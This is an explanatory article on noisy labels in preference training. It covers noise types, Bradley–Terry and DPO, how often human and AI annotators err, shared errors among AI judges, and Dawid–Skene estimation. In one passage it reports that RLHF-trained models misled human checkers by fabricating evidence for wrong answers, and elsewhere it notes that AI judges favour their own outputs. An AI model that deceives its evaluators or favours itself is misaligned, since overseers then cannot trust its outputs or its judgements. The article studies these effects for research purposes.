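# Learning from wrong labels, and why they matter for preference optimisation

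## What are noisy labels, and where do they enter preference training?

Label noise is a mismatch between the label recorded for an example and the correct one. The term comes from supervised learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from examples that already have answers attached. For example, the developers of a phone app that sorts photographs into dogs, cats and fish collect thousands of pictures, and people label each one with the name of the animal in it. The app learns a classifier from these labelled pictures, which is a function that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class. A few of the labels are noisy because people who were in a hurry or looking at dark pictures labelled some dogs as cats.

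Training a classifier means reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly a prediction fits the recorded label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to that label. Suppose it gives a picture of a dog 90% for "dog" and 8% for "cat". The loss is −log 0.90, about 0.11, if the recorded label is "dog", and −log 0.08, about 2.53, if it is "cat". Training changes the classifier's parameters in small steps to lower the average loss over the dataset. Only the recorded labels enter that average, so a dog mislabelled as a cat pushes the classifier strongly away from a correct prediction. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites reported shares of wrong labels from 8% to 38.5% in real-world datasets.

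### Kinds of label noise

Researchers classify label noise by what the probability of an error depends on. Under uniform noise, which many papers call "symmetric", every example has the same probability ε, the noise rate, of being mislabelled, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. If the classes are dog, cat and fish and ε is 20%, a dog keeps its label 80% of the time, is labelled a cat 10% of the time, and is labelled a fish 10% of the time. This is a poor model of real mistakes, since people rarely mistake a dog for a fish, but experimenters often use it because it has only one parameter and is easy to code.

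In class-dependent noise the chance of an error depends on the true class. A dog is more likely to pass for a cat than for a fish, to use the example that Song and colleagues give. The usual description is a transition matrix T, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of true class i ends up with the label j. Here is one for the photo app, with invented numbers:

| True class | Recorded as dog | Recorded as cat | Recorded as fish |
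|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Cat | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Fish | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

Each row adds up to one. If the dataset holds equally many of each animal, the overall noise rate is 12%, the average of 20%, 14% and 2%. This average doesn't show how unevenly the errors are spread. A dog is ten times as likely as a fish to be mislabelled, and about one in six pictures labelled as cats shows a dog.

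Class-dependent noise is the standard assumption in the field, according to *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026), and it has worked in practice even where error rates vary from one example to the next. That paper puts the recorded class first in the matrix, the reverse of the order used here, so the order of the indices needs checking in every source. The assumption is attractive because a matrix has a limited number of entries, which one can hope to estimate. Estimating them still requires a further assumption, for instance that each label is more likely to be given to an example of its own class than to an example of any other class. The "cat" column above meets this condition, since 0.86 exceeds 0.18 and 0.01. Without such an assumption, a dataset in which every dog was labelled "cat" and every cat "dog" would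 look exactly like a clean one.

With instance-dependent noise, the probability of an error depends on the individual example. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to be misdiagnosed than a sharp one. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) created such errors by degrading inputs in known ways and having a pool of classifiers label the results. When a photograph of a dog loses contrast, the dog becomes a silhouette that resembles a black cat, and when the strokes of a handwritten 4 thicken, its top closes and it looks like a 9. Two datasets with the same noise rate can differ in difficulty. Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two popular methods for learning from noisy labels, failed on some of these datasets in ways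 that did not show up at comparable noise levels when the errors came from unreliable raters.

*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) still uses the older statistical names for these three cases: noise completely at random (uniform), at random (class-dependent) and not at random (instance-dependent). "At random" is a little misleading for class-dependent noise, because the errors follow a pattern, such as regularly confusing dogs with cats.

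Whether errors cancel across annotators also matters. A slip of the mouse is a random error, and a second annotator is unlikely to repeat it. If three annotators each make independent mistakes on 20% of two-way choices, their majority vote is wrong on about 10%. A systematic error has a cause that the annotators share, such as a bad example in their instructions, so a majority vote of three hundred annotators can be wrong as often as a single annotator. Uniform noise is random by construction, but confusion between similar classes or over poor pictures is usually at least partly systematic.

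### Preference pairs and reward models

Tuning a language model calls for a different sort of label, because most prompts have no single right answer to record. People also find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this as a core reason why comparisons work so well as training data. Each comparison is stored as a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two outputs, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The annotator may be a person or a strong language model.

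A preference label is relative. Lambert points out that both answers may be false, in which case the chosen one is only less bad. Many labelling interfaces offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but training reduces the reply to a single bit, so the strength of the preference is lost. A scale with an even number of points has no middle, so an annotator who sees no difference must still pick a side. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) distinguishes between reversed comparisons, in which the annotator prefers the worse answer, ties that the interface forced into a choice, and labels that match the true preference only with some probability.

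To learn from choices like these, one needs a model of how they come about. The usual one bears the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952; chess ratings rest on the same formula with a different scale. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every output has a hidden score r, and that

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating the model as a local approximation that is useful because it yields a simple loss. Using the model does not require believing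 that human values are single numbers.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the lower-scoring answer wins 27% of the time at a score gap of 1, even without mislabelling. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, distinguish this randomness from mislabelling. In their "mislabelled" data, each correct label flips with probability ε. In their "uncertain" data, the annotator chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with the score gap divided by ω, so a large ω makes every choice close to a coin toss. Uncertainty fades as the gap between two answers grows, but a flip rate of 20% leaves one label in five wrong however large the gap. Real annotators presumably produce both kinds of noise. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip probability vary from pair to pair, which extends instance-dependent noise to preferences.

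A reward model is a network that estimates the hidden scores. It is usually a language model with a small added layer that turns the model's internal state into one number. It trains on the loss −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where r is the reward model's score, x is the prompt, y⁺ is the answer recorded as chosen and y⁻ is the rejected one. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one.

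Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, using written examples. They then collect preference pairs and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they tune the language model, now called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model as it was before this tuning. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern for this method, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. A wrong label enters at the second step and affects the policy only through the reward model's scores.

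### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the policy writes answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) the same probability under the reference model. For any reward r, mathematicians already knew which policy strikes the best balance between high reward and staying close to the reference:

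π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible text, which is hopeless in practice. But one can solve the formula for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the Z term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which a developer can compute from the policy and the reference model alone:

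loss = −log σ(m)

m = β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ]

The margin m is β times the difference between the two logarithms. The first logarithm measures how much more probable the chosen answer has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. In the reinforcement-learning objective, a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

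Lambert reports in the November 2026 version of the book that DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in published comparisons, but developers of leading models still use it widely because it is much simpler. Many of the pairs they use for DPO are now labelled by a language model.

A flipped pair is a preference pair whose chosen and rejected outputs have changed places in the record. For one prompt about boiling an egg, the data would look like this:

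| Field | Correct record | Flipped record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk? | How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk? |
| Chosen | About ten minutes. | About two minutes. |
| Rejected | About two minutes. | About ten minutes. |

Nothing else in the record differs, and no field marks the error. When training starts, the policy is identical to the reference model, so the margin m is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, for both records. Suppose that later the log-probability of the ten-minute answer has risen by 2, that of the two-minute answer has fallen by 3, and β is 0.1. The correct record then has a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47. The flipped record has a margin of −0.5 and a loss of 0.97, and training can lower that loss only by making the two-minute answer more probable relative to the ten-minute one.

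Experimenters make flipped pairs by swapping the two answers. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), for example, swaps the answers in each training pair with a preset probability ε. These injected errors come on top of those already in the dataset. Im and Li mention estimated error rates above 25% for HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences. If a quarter of the pairs start out wrong, swapping a random 20% of all pairs leaves 35% wrong, since some swaps correct a wrong pair. The noise rate on a graph's axis is therefore often only the rate of added noise.

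### A classifier of pairs that also has to write

Preference learning can be treated as binary classification, as *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows. The input is a pair of answers in some order, and the label is +1 if the first one won and −1 if the second did. The prediction is the difference between the two answers' scores, and its sign gives the predicted winner. DPO uses the logistic loss of ordinary logistic regression, SLiC uses the hinge loss of support vector machines, and IPO uses the squared loss. The paper also lists classification losses that had no counterpart in preference tuning at the time, including the Savage loss of 2008, which has a record of tolerating outliers. Decades of work on wrong labels in classification are therefore at least a source of hypotheses about preference learning.

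The translation also simplifies the list of noise types, because the order of the two answers is arbitrary and swapping them reverses the label. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use this to replace class-dependent noise on pairs with uniform noise at the average rate. In their example, the first answer is better in 80% of pairs, and annotators label all of those correctly but get half of the remaining 20% wrong. After the positions are randomly shuffled, the noise rate is 10% whether the better answer comes first or second.

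Shuffling the answers in each pair does not remove every bias. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always favours answers from GPT-4 over those from the older GPT-3.5, whatever their quality. After shuffling, the errors no longer depend on position, but they still all fall on pairs in which GPT-3.5 wrote the better answer. A network that can recognise GPT-4's style can learn the bias from these errors. For pairs, then, the noise that matters besides uniform noise is instance-dependent.

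The analogy with classification is weaker still when it comes to the model's output. A photo classifier only has to pick the right class, but a policy has to generate text, and the margin measures only how the probabilities of two particular answers have changed relative to each other. Both answers can become less probable while the margin grows, as long as the rejected one falls faster, and the lost probability then goes to other text that appears nowhere in the data. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They trained a small model, OLMo-1B, on single prompts to prefer the answer "No" over "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests,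 and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Wrong labels caused neither result. Razin and colleagues trace the effect to pairs whose two answers are too similar in the model's internal representation, and filtering out such pairs largely prevented it.

This makes the damage from label noise harder to measure. Im and Li count an unseen pair as correct when its margin is positive. This is the natural measure for a classifier, and it is the one their theory bounds. But a policy can do well on this measure and still write worse answers than before, so experiments on flipped pairs also need to evaluate the text the policy produces.

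## Why do human and machine annotators give wrong labels, and how often?

In one example from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The dataset lists the reply "That's a tough one" as chosen over a paragraph of sensible advice. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give this pair as an example of an incorrect preference in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. Nobody recorded how the label came about, but a wrong click or an annotator who had stopped reading would explain it. To learn which causes are common, researchers have to watch annotators at work or ask them again.

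### Errors by people

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and write a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the annotators reviewed everyone's reasons, without names attached, and failed to uphold 11.4% of their own. Some of these were slips. For example, one annotator had justified a label on a passage about Jesuits in Asia with a remark about a speaker who does not understand, which presumably belonged to another item. But 11.4% is too high an estimate of carelessness in general, because the items came from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and reading other people's reasons may have changed some annotators' minds.

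People are also bad at noticing that a label differs from what they chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 crowd workers to pick the better of two AI answers and then justify the choice on a second page. In four trials per person, the second page showed the rejected answer as if the worker had picked it. The workers missed 91% of these swaps. One worker chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet. The second page showed only one answer, so the workers had nothing to compare it with. Still, asking annotators to explain their choices evidently catches few wrong clicks.

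Software can mislabel data too. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of answers rated by a language model. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. The bug went unnoticed for months until someone found it by looking through the data.

Many errors happen because the annotator can't tell which answer is right in the time available. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to check a model's answer to a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to check a short program. The participants had relevant experience and earned more for correct verdicts, but they were wrong on 41–43% of the answers and 31% of the programs. After the models were trained with RLHF, these error rates rose to 48–58% and 46%. The models had barely become more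 accurate, but they were more convincing, for instance because they made up evidence for wrong answers. The noise rate of human labels therefore depends on the model that wrote the outputs, and an old estimate may be too low for a newer model. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so we can't tell from their results how much of the error came from haste and how much from lack of knowledge.

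A confident tone makes factual errors harder to spot. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowd workers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset. The crowd workers missed more factual errors in the authoritative answers than in the others. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Ratings of overall quality correlated with assertiveness (0.68), though this may be because good answers sound more assured. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because they were long or flattering.

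An annotator can also follow vague instructions carefully and still record something other than what the developer wanted. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each can answer consistently, so repeating the question does not reveal the misunderstanding. (The next section discusses whether such a label is wrong or only expresses a different taste.) Annotators also have to enter a label when they have little reason to prefer either answer, as with a routine greeting. In two datasets of human ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues removed the annotators who were least consistent across similar prompts. The majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful then changed for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much the verdicts depend on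 the choice of annotators, but not which verdicts were correct.

Low effort probably causes fewer wrong labels than one might think, at least in studies that screen for it. Hosking and colleagues slipped in answers that belonged to other prompts, and the crowd workers rated these lower more than 97% of the time. The same people agreed well on whether a model had refused a request (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on whether an answer contained factual errors (0.64). Checking facts takes more work, so an annotator can pass every attention check and still skip it. Speed is a poor warning sign of bad labelling, since *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found no relation between how fast annotators labelled tweets and how well they agreed. Agreement fell from 0.98 when they labelled the same tweet within a minute of each other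 to about 0.65 when they labelled it more than a day apart. But the longest gaps were in the later batches, when the annotators were under academic pressure, so the delay itself may not be the cause.

Finally, some pairs of answers are so close in quality that an annotator's choice between them is effectively random. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who wants help with a running routine. One answer asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of programme they are looking for.

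### Do annotators agree with themselves?

People may choose differently when they judge the same pair of answers again, because their preferences are weak or because they make mistakes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had participants compare pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, where one answer drew on personal details about the participant. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had first rated one answer "much better" and fell to 59% when they had rated it "slightly better".

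These figures can be converted into noise rates if we assume that each person has a fixed true preference and that each judgement differs from it independently with probability e. Two judgements then agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − e)² + e². For e = 0.2 this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so 68% self-agreement corresponds to a noise rate of 20%. By the same calculation, the noise rates for the "much" and "slightly" groups are about 15% and 29%. The uncertainty is large with only 75 pairs, and some participants may have changed their minds rather than made an error.

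Other tasks give steadier results. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reversed order. No repeated rating differed from the original by more than one point. This is an easier test than the one that gave 68%, because it counts one-point changes as consistent. On a preference scale without a middle option, a one-point change from "A is slightly better" to "B is slightly better" reverses the preference label.

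Experts can also label the same text differently on different occasions. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and name the function of each, then repeat the task months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but named the segments differently. The changes followed a pattern, with the sequence of functions starting one step earlier or later. One expert and three myths are too few to estimate how often this happens in general, but the study shows that a person's inconsistency can be systematic.

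### Errors by AI annotators

A language model that compares answers is usually called a "judge". In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges released between April 2024 and March 2026. They used three sets of test pairs. MT-Bench has open-ended prompts with preferences from human experts, JudgeBench has answers that are objectively right or wrong, and RewardBench has pairs with a predetermined better answer.

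Position bias is a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first, or second, in the prompt. Norman and colleagues showed each MT-Bench pair in both orders, so an impartial judge would pick each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 came within half a percentage point of that. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5 and the small model Qwen 3 8B by 19. The two worst judges were also highly repeatable, with a test–retest reliability above 0.95. Unlike human annotators, who waver, these models repeat the same mistake, so a consistency check would not have caught it.

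Recent measurements of length bias in AI judges conflict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the answers, at most 0.01 for any of the 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) instead padded answers with filler and counted how often judges preferred the longer version. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the padded answers, with scores of 0.44 and 0.40, where 0 means no bias. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer, with a score of −0.12. Padding is the better test, because longer natural answers often contain more useful content. It would be surprising if 21 judges showed no correlation on natural answers, so the near-zero figures may partly reflect how the correlation was measured. Developers who use AI annotators would benefit from testing their own judge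 on padded pairs.

Self-preference is harder to measure, because when a strong model picks its own answer over another model's, the answer may really be better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, therefore used only pairs of equally good answers. Two other models scored every answer from 0 to 10, and a pair counted as equal if the average scores were at most 0.25 apart. The researchers then compared how often a judge chose its own answer with a baseline from pairs in which it had no stake. Across 20 models, more capable judges were often no less biased than weaker ones, and sometimes more biased. Asking for separate verdicts on several aspects of quality reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The method depends on the two scoring models. When human experts sorted the answers into groups of equal quality, their grouping matched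 the models' in 79.8% of pairs on deliberately difficult cases.

Judges also go wrong on questions that they can't answer themselves. A model that can't solve a maths problem has to go by how convincing the two solutions look, much like the participants in Wen and colleagues' study. On MT-Bench, which covers matters of style and helpfulness, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with human experts in 84% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 85%. On JudgeBench, where the problems have checkable answers, Llama was right 66% of the time and Claude 96%, compared with 50% for guessing. AI annotators have thus become much more accurate on such problems, but a developer who picks a judge by its MT-Bench score would not see the difference.

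Subtle preferences are still hard for language models to label. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a language model label preference pairs, then trained a reward model on those labels. The labels mostly matched human ones where the reward model scored the chosen answer much higher than the rejected one, but the match got worse as this gap shrank. The language model's errors were therefore instance-dependent, concentrated on the pairs most useful for training a model that already gets the obvious cases right.

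Reward models can also supply labels, but they learn a scoring rule from one collection of pairs, and that rule may not hold for other kinds of text. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, ready-made reward models predicted which answer a participant strongly preferred only 58.8% of the time, and a language-model judge did so 59.6% of the time. Both chose answers that used the participant's personal details far more often than the participants did. A model trained on this kind of preference reached 72.8%. Participants repeated only 74% of their strong preferences, so part of the remaining error must lie in the human labels.

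### Published rates of disagreement

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collected published figures and concluded that 20–40% of the preference pairs in use are noisy. The table below combines some of its figures with newer ones. TL;DR is a set of summaries of Reddit posts.

| Data | Annotator | Compared with | Disagreement | Reported by |
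|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | Anthropic researchers | about 37% | Wang and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | 50 new crowd workers | Labels in the dataset | 44% | Wu |
| OpenAI's comparisons | Hired labellers | One another | 27% | Wang and colleagues |
| MT-Bench | People | Other people | 19% without ties, 37% with ties | Gao and colleagues |
| MT-Bench | 21 language models | Human experts, without ties | 15–21% | Norman and colleagues |
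| RewardBench | 21 language models | Predetermined better answer | 4–17% | Norman and colleagues |
| JudgeBench | 21 language models | Objectively correct answer | 4–36% | Norman and colleagues |
| TL;DR | Language model | Human preferences | 22% | Gao and colleagues |
| TL;DR | Reward models | Human preferences | 21–27% | Gao and colleagues |
| Meta's helpfulness and safety data | Reward models | Human preferences | 36–37% | Gao and colleagues |
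| Answers using personal details | Users, after three days | Their own first choice | 32% | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* |
| Answers using personal details | Language model | Users' strong preferences | 40% | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* |

Only the JudgeBench row comes close to measuring error rather than disagreement. In the other rows, the reference label may itself be wrong, or the two annotators may want different things. The 37% disagreement for HH-RLHF would be the crowd workers' noise rate if the researchers were always right. If both groups were equally fallible and erred independently, the formula for self-agreement would apply, and each would be wrong about 24% of the time. Under the same assumptions, the 27% disagreement for OpenAI's labellers would imply a noise rate of 16%. Errors shared by both sides would make the true rate higher than these estimates, because they don't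 appear as disagreement. The 20–40% range therefore measures disagreement, and the noise rate could be a good deal lower.

Agreement rates also need to be compared with chance, since an annotator who tosses a coin agrees with any set of binary labels about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this using the formula (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. If c is 50%, agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.70. Norman and colleagues report a kappa of only about 0.48 for judges with 85% agreement on MT-Bench. The difference presumably comes from ties, which the 85% figure leaves out.

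Errors are rarer where a question has a generally accepted answer. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They used an algorithm to flag labels to which a trained classifier gave a low probability, and crowd workers then checked those labels. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, with about 6% wrong in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 10% in the drawing collection QuickDraw. The true rates could be higher, since nobody rechecked the labels the algorithm had not flagged. Later audits found similar problems in tests for language models. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) estimated that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam, contain an error,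 and they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked.

An audit can also go wrong. In one task in *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), people and language models marked factual errors in generated texts. When the researchers rechecked samples, they accepted only 45% of the human marks and about 50% of the models'. Comparing the models only with the human marks would have made the models look far worse than they were. For preference data, *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) mentions that the makers of RewardBench removed incorrect labels by hand. It also tests votes among reward models as an automatic way to clean a dataset.

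### What a majority vote can and cannot remove

The traditional remedy for unreliable annotators is to ask several of them and take the majority label. If three annotators each get 20% of two-way choices wrong and their errors are independent, the majority label is wrong on only about 10% of choices. This is the probability that at least two of them err on the same choice, 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

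Now suppose that half of the errors have a common cause. On 10% of the pairs the worse answer is much longer, say, and every annotator falls for it. On the other 90% each annotator errs independently with probability 1/9. Each one is still wrong on 20% of all pairs, but voting now helps much less:

| Number of annotators | Majority wrong, all errors independent | Majority wrong, half of the errors shared |
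|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |

As the number of annotators grows, the middle column approaches zero and the right-hand column approaches 10%. If the annotators shared all their errors, every entry would be 20%.

The statistician Leslie Kish's survey formula expresses the loss as an effective number of votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of annotators and φ is the average correlation between their errors. In the example φ is 0.44, so nine annotators count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about 2.0 independent ones. The formula concerns the precision of averages, so it is only a rough guide to majority votes.

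The example is close to what happens with language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine judges from seven companies and measured an average correlation of 0.44 on RewardBench. The panel was right on 92.7% of the pairs. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached 99.5%, and the best single judge reached 95.5%. On a task like that of Weber-Genzel and colleagues, in which 100 people had labelled each item, the panel agreed with the human majority on 72.0% of items, whereas independent judges would have agreed with it on about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 of those 1,000 items, and 9.1% of these unanimous verdicts were wrong.

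Kohli calculated that the difficulty of the items explained less than a seventh of the shortfall on the main dataset. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes. In about half of the cases where all nine were wrong, they had labelled two sentences as contradictory when people saw no contradiction, which looks like a shared habit.

Machine errors are shared within a dataset because a single model applies the same biases to every pair it labels, whereas two hundred crowd workers each have their own. Asking the model again hardly helps because its verdicts are highly repeatable. Errors are probably shared across models because their training data and methods are similar, although Kohli's experiment did not test the cause. Using models from different companies made little difference, and the most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini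 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from two different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

People did better in the same study, with an estimated 4 to 6 effective votes from ten labels. This may be too favourable, because Kohli drew each vote at random from an item's 100 labels, which hides any habits that groups of people share. A person who reviews a model's labels can adopt its errors, so adding a reviewer does not guarantee an independent vote. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators did subjective tasks, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions did not make the annotators faster, but they made them feel more confident and moved their labels towards the model's.

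### Estimating errors without an answer key

A majority vote gives every annotator equal weight, though some are more accurate than others. If the correct labels were available, we could measure each annotator's error rate and weight the votes accordingly. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do this without the correct labels. They were working on medical records, where several clinicians may record different answers for the same patient.

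The method starts from a provisional answer for each item, for example the majority vote. It then alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's error rates by comparing the annotator's labels with the provisional answers.
2. Use these error rates to work out how probable each possible answer is for every item.

The probabilities from step 2 become the new provisional answers. An item that is 70% likely to have a certain label counts as 0.7 of an item with that label in the next round of step 1. The steps repeat until the numbers barely change. In the full model, every annotator has a separate transition matrix, like the one for the photo app. For preference pairs in random order, one accuracy per annotator is enough for an illustration.

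Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal have judged ten pairs. They all agree on five. Cal is outvoted on two, Ben on another two and Ana on the last one. Ana therefore agrees with the majority on nine pairs, and Ben and Cal on eight each, so the first estimates of their accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8.

In step 2, an annotator with accuracy a contributes odds of a / (1 − a) to the answer they chose. Ana's odds are 9, and Ben's and Cal's are 4 each. On pair 10, Ben and Cal disagree with Ana, so the odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 9 in favour of their answer. The majority answer is therefore correct with probability 16/25, or 64%. On pairs 6 to 9, Ana and one other person outvote the third, and the majority answer is correct with probability 90%.

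Back in step 1, these uncertain answers bring the estimates down to 0.89 for Ana and 0.76 for Ben and Cal. The majority answer on pair 10 then drops to 55%, and after two more rounds it falls below one half. In the end Ana's accuracy settles at 0.95 and that of the other two at 0.72:

| Pairs | Votes | Majority right, first round | Majority right, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | All agree | 99% | 99% |
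| 6–7 | Ana and Ben against Cal | 90% | 95% |
| 8–9 | Ana and Cal against Ben | 90% | 95% |
| 10 | Ben and Cal against Ana | 64% | 28% |

The method's label for pair 10 differs from the majority's because of how often the annotators agree with one another. Ana agrees with Ben on seven pairs and with Cal on seven, but Ben and Cal agree on only six. If errors are independent, the person who agrees most with the others is probably the most accurate. Ten pairs are far too few to trust such estimates in practice.

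The calculation fails when annotators make the same errors. If Ben and Cal always pick the longer answer, they agree on all ten pairs and win every vote, so the method estimates their accuracy at 100%. Ana's estimated accuracy falls every time she correctly prefers the shorter answer. Kohli's panel had a milder version of this problem. On the main dataset, the Dawid–Skene method scored 70.7%, slightly below the 72.0% from a plain majority vote. Weighting each judge by its accuracy against the human answers reached only 72.2%.

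When annotators agree, their votes alone do not show whether they are right or have all made the same mistake. To estimate how often machine-labelled preferences are wrong, developers therefore need at least a small sample of labels from a source with different weaknesses, such as experts without a time limit or, for programs, a thorough set of tests.

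## When is a preference label wrong rather than a minority opinion?

Suppose three of four annotators prefer a short answer and the fourth picks a long one. The fourth may have clicked the wrong button, or may like long answers. The label looks the same in both cases, but a developer would want to correct a misclick and might want to keep a label that reflects an unusual taste.

### Four sources of disagreement

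Here is one example of each common reason two annotators may record opposite labels. The necklace and video-game prompts come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of real pairs on which people disagreed. The example of a slip is the HH-RLHF pair about studying for a test, and the near-tie is invented.

| Source | Prompt | One answer | The other answer | What would reveal it |
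|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | How do I study efficiently for a test? | A paragraph of sensible advice | "That's a tough one" | The same person, asked again, picks the advice |
| Near-tie | What is the capital of Australia? | "Canberra." | "It's Canberra." | Annotators use a tie button if they have one |
| Taste or values | Is a gold or a silver necklace a better gift? | 356 words on factors to consider | 53 words that leave it to personal preference | Each person makes the same choice again |
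| Conflicting dimensions | Which concepts would you use in a video game about overthrowing the US government? | A list of ideas | A refusal | Choices change when the instructions ask for the safer answer instead of the more helpful one |

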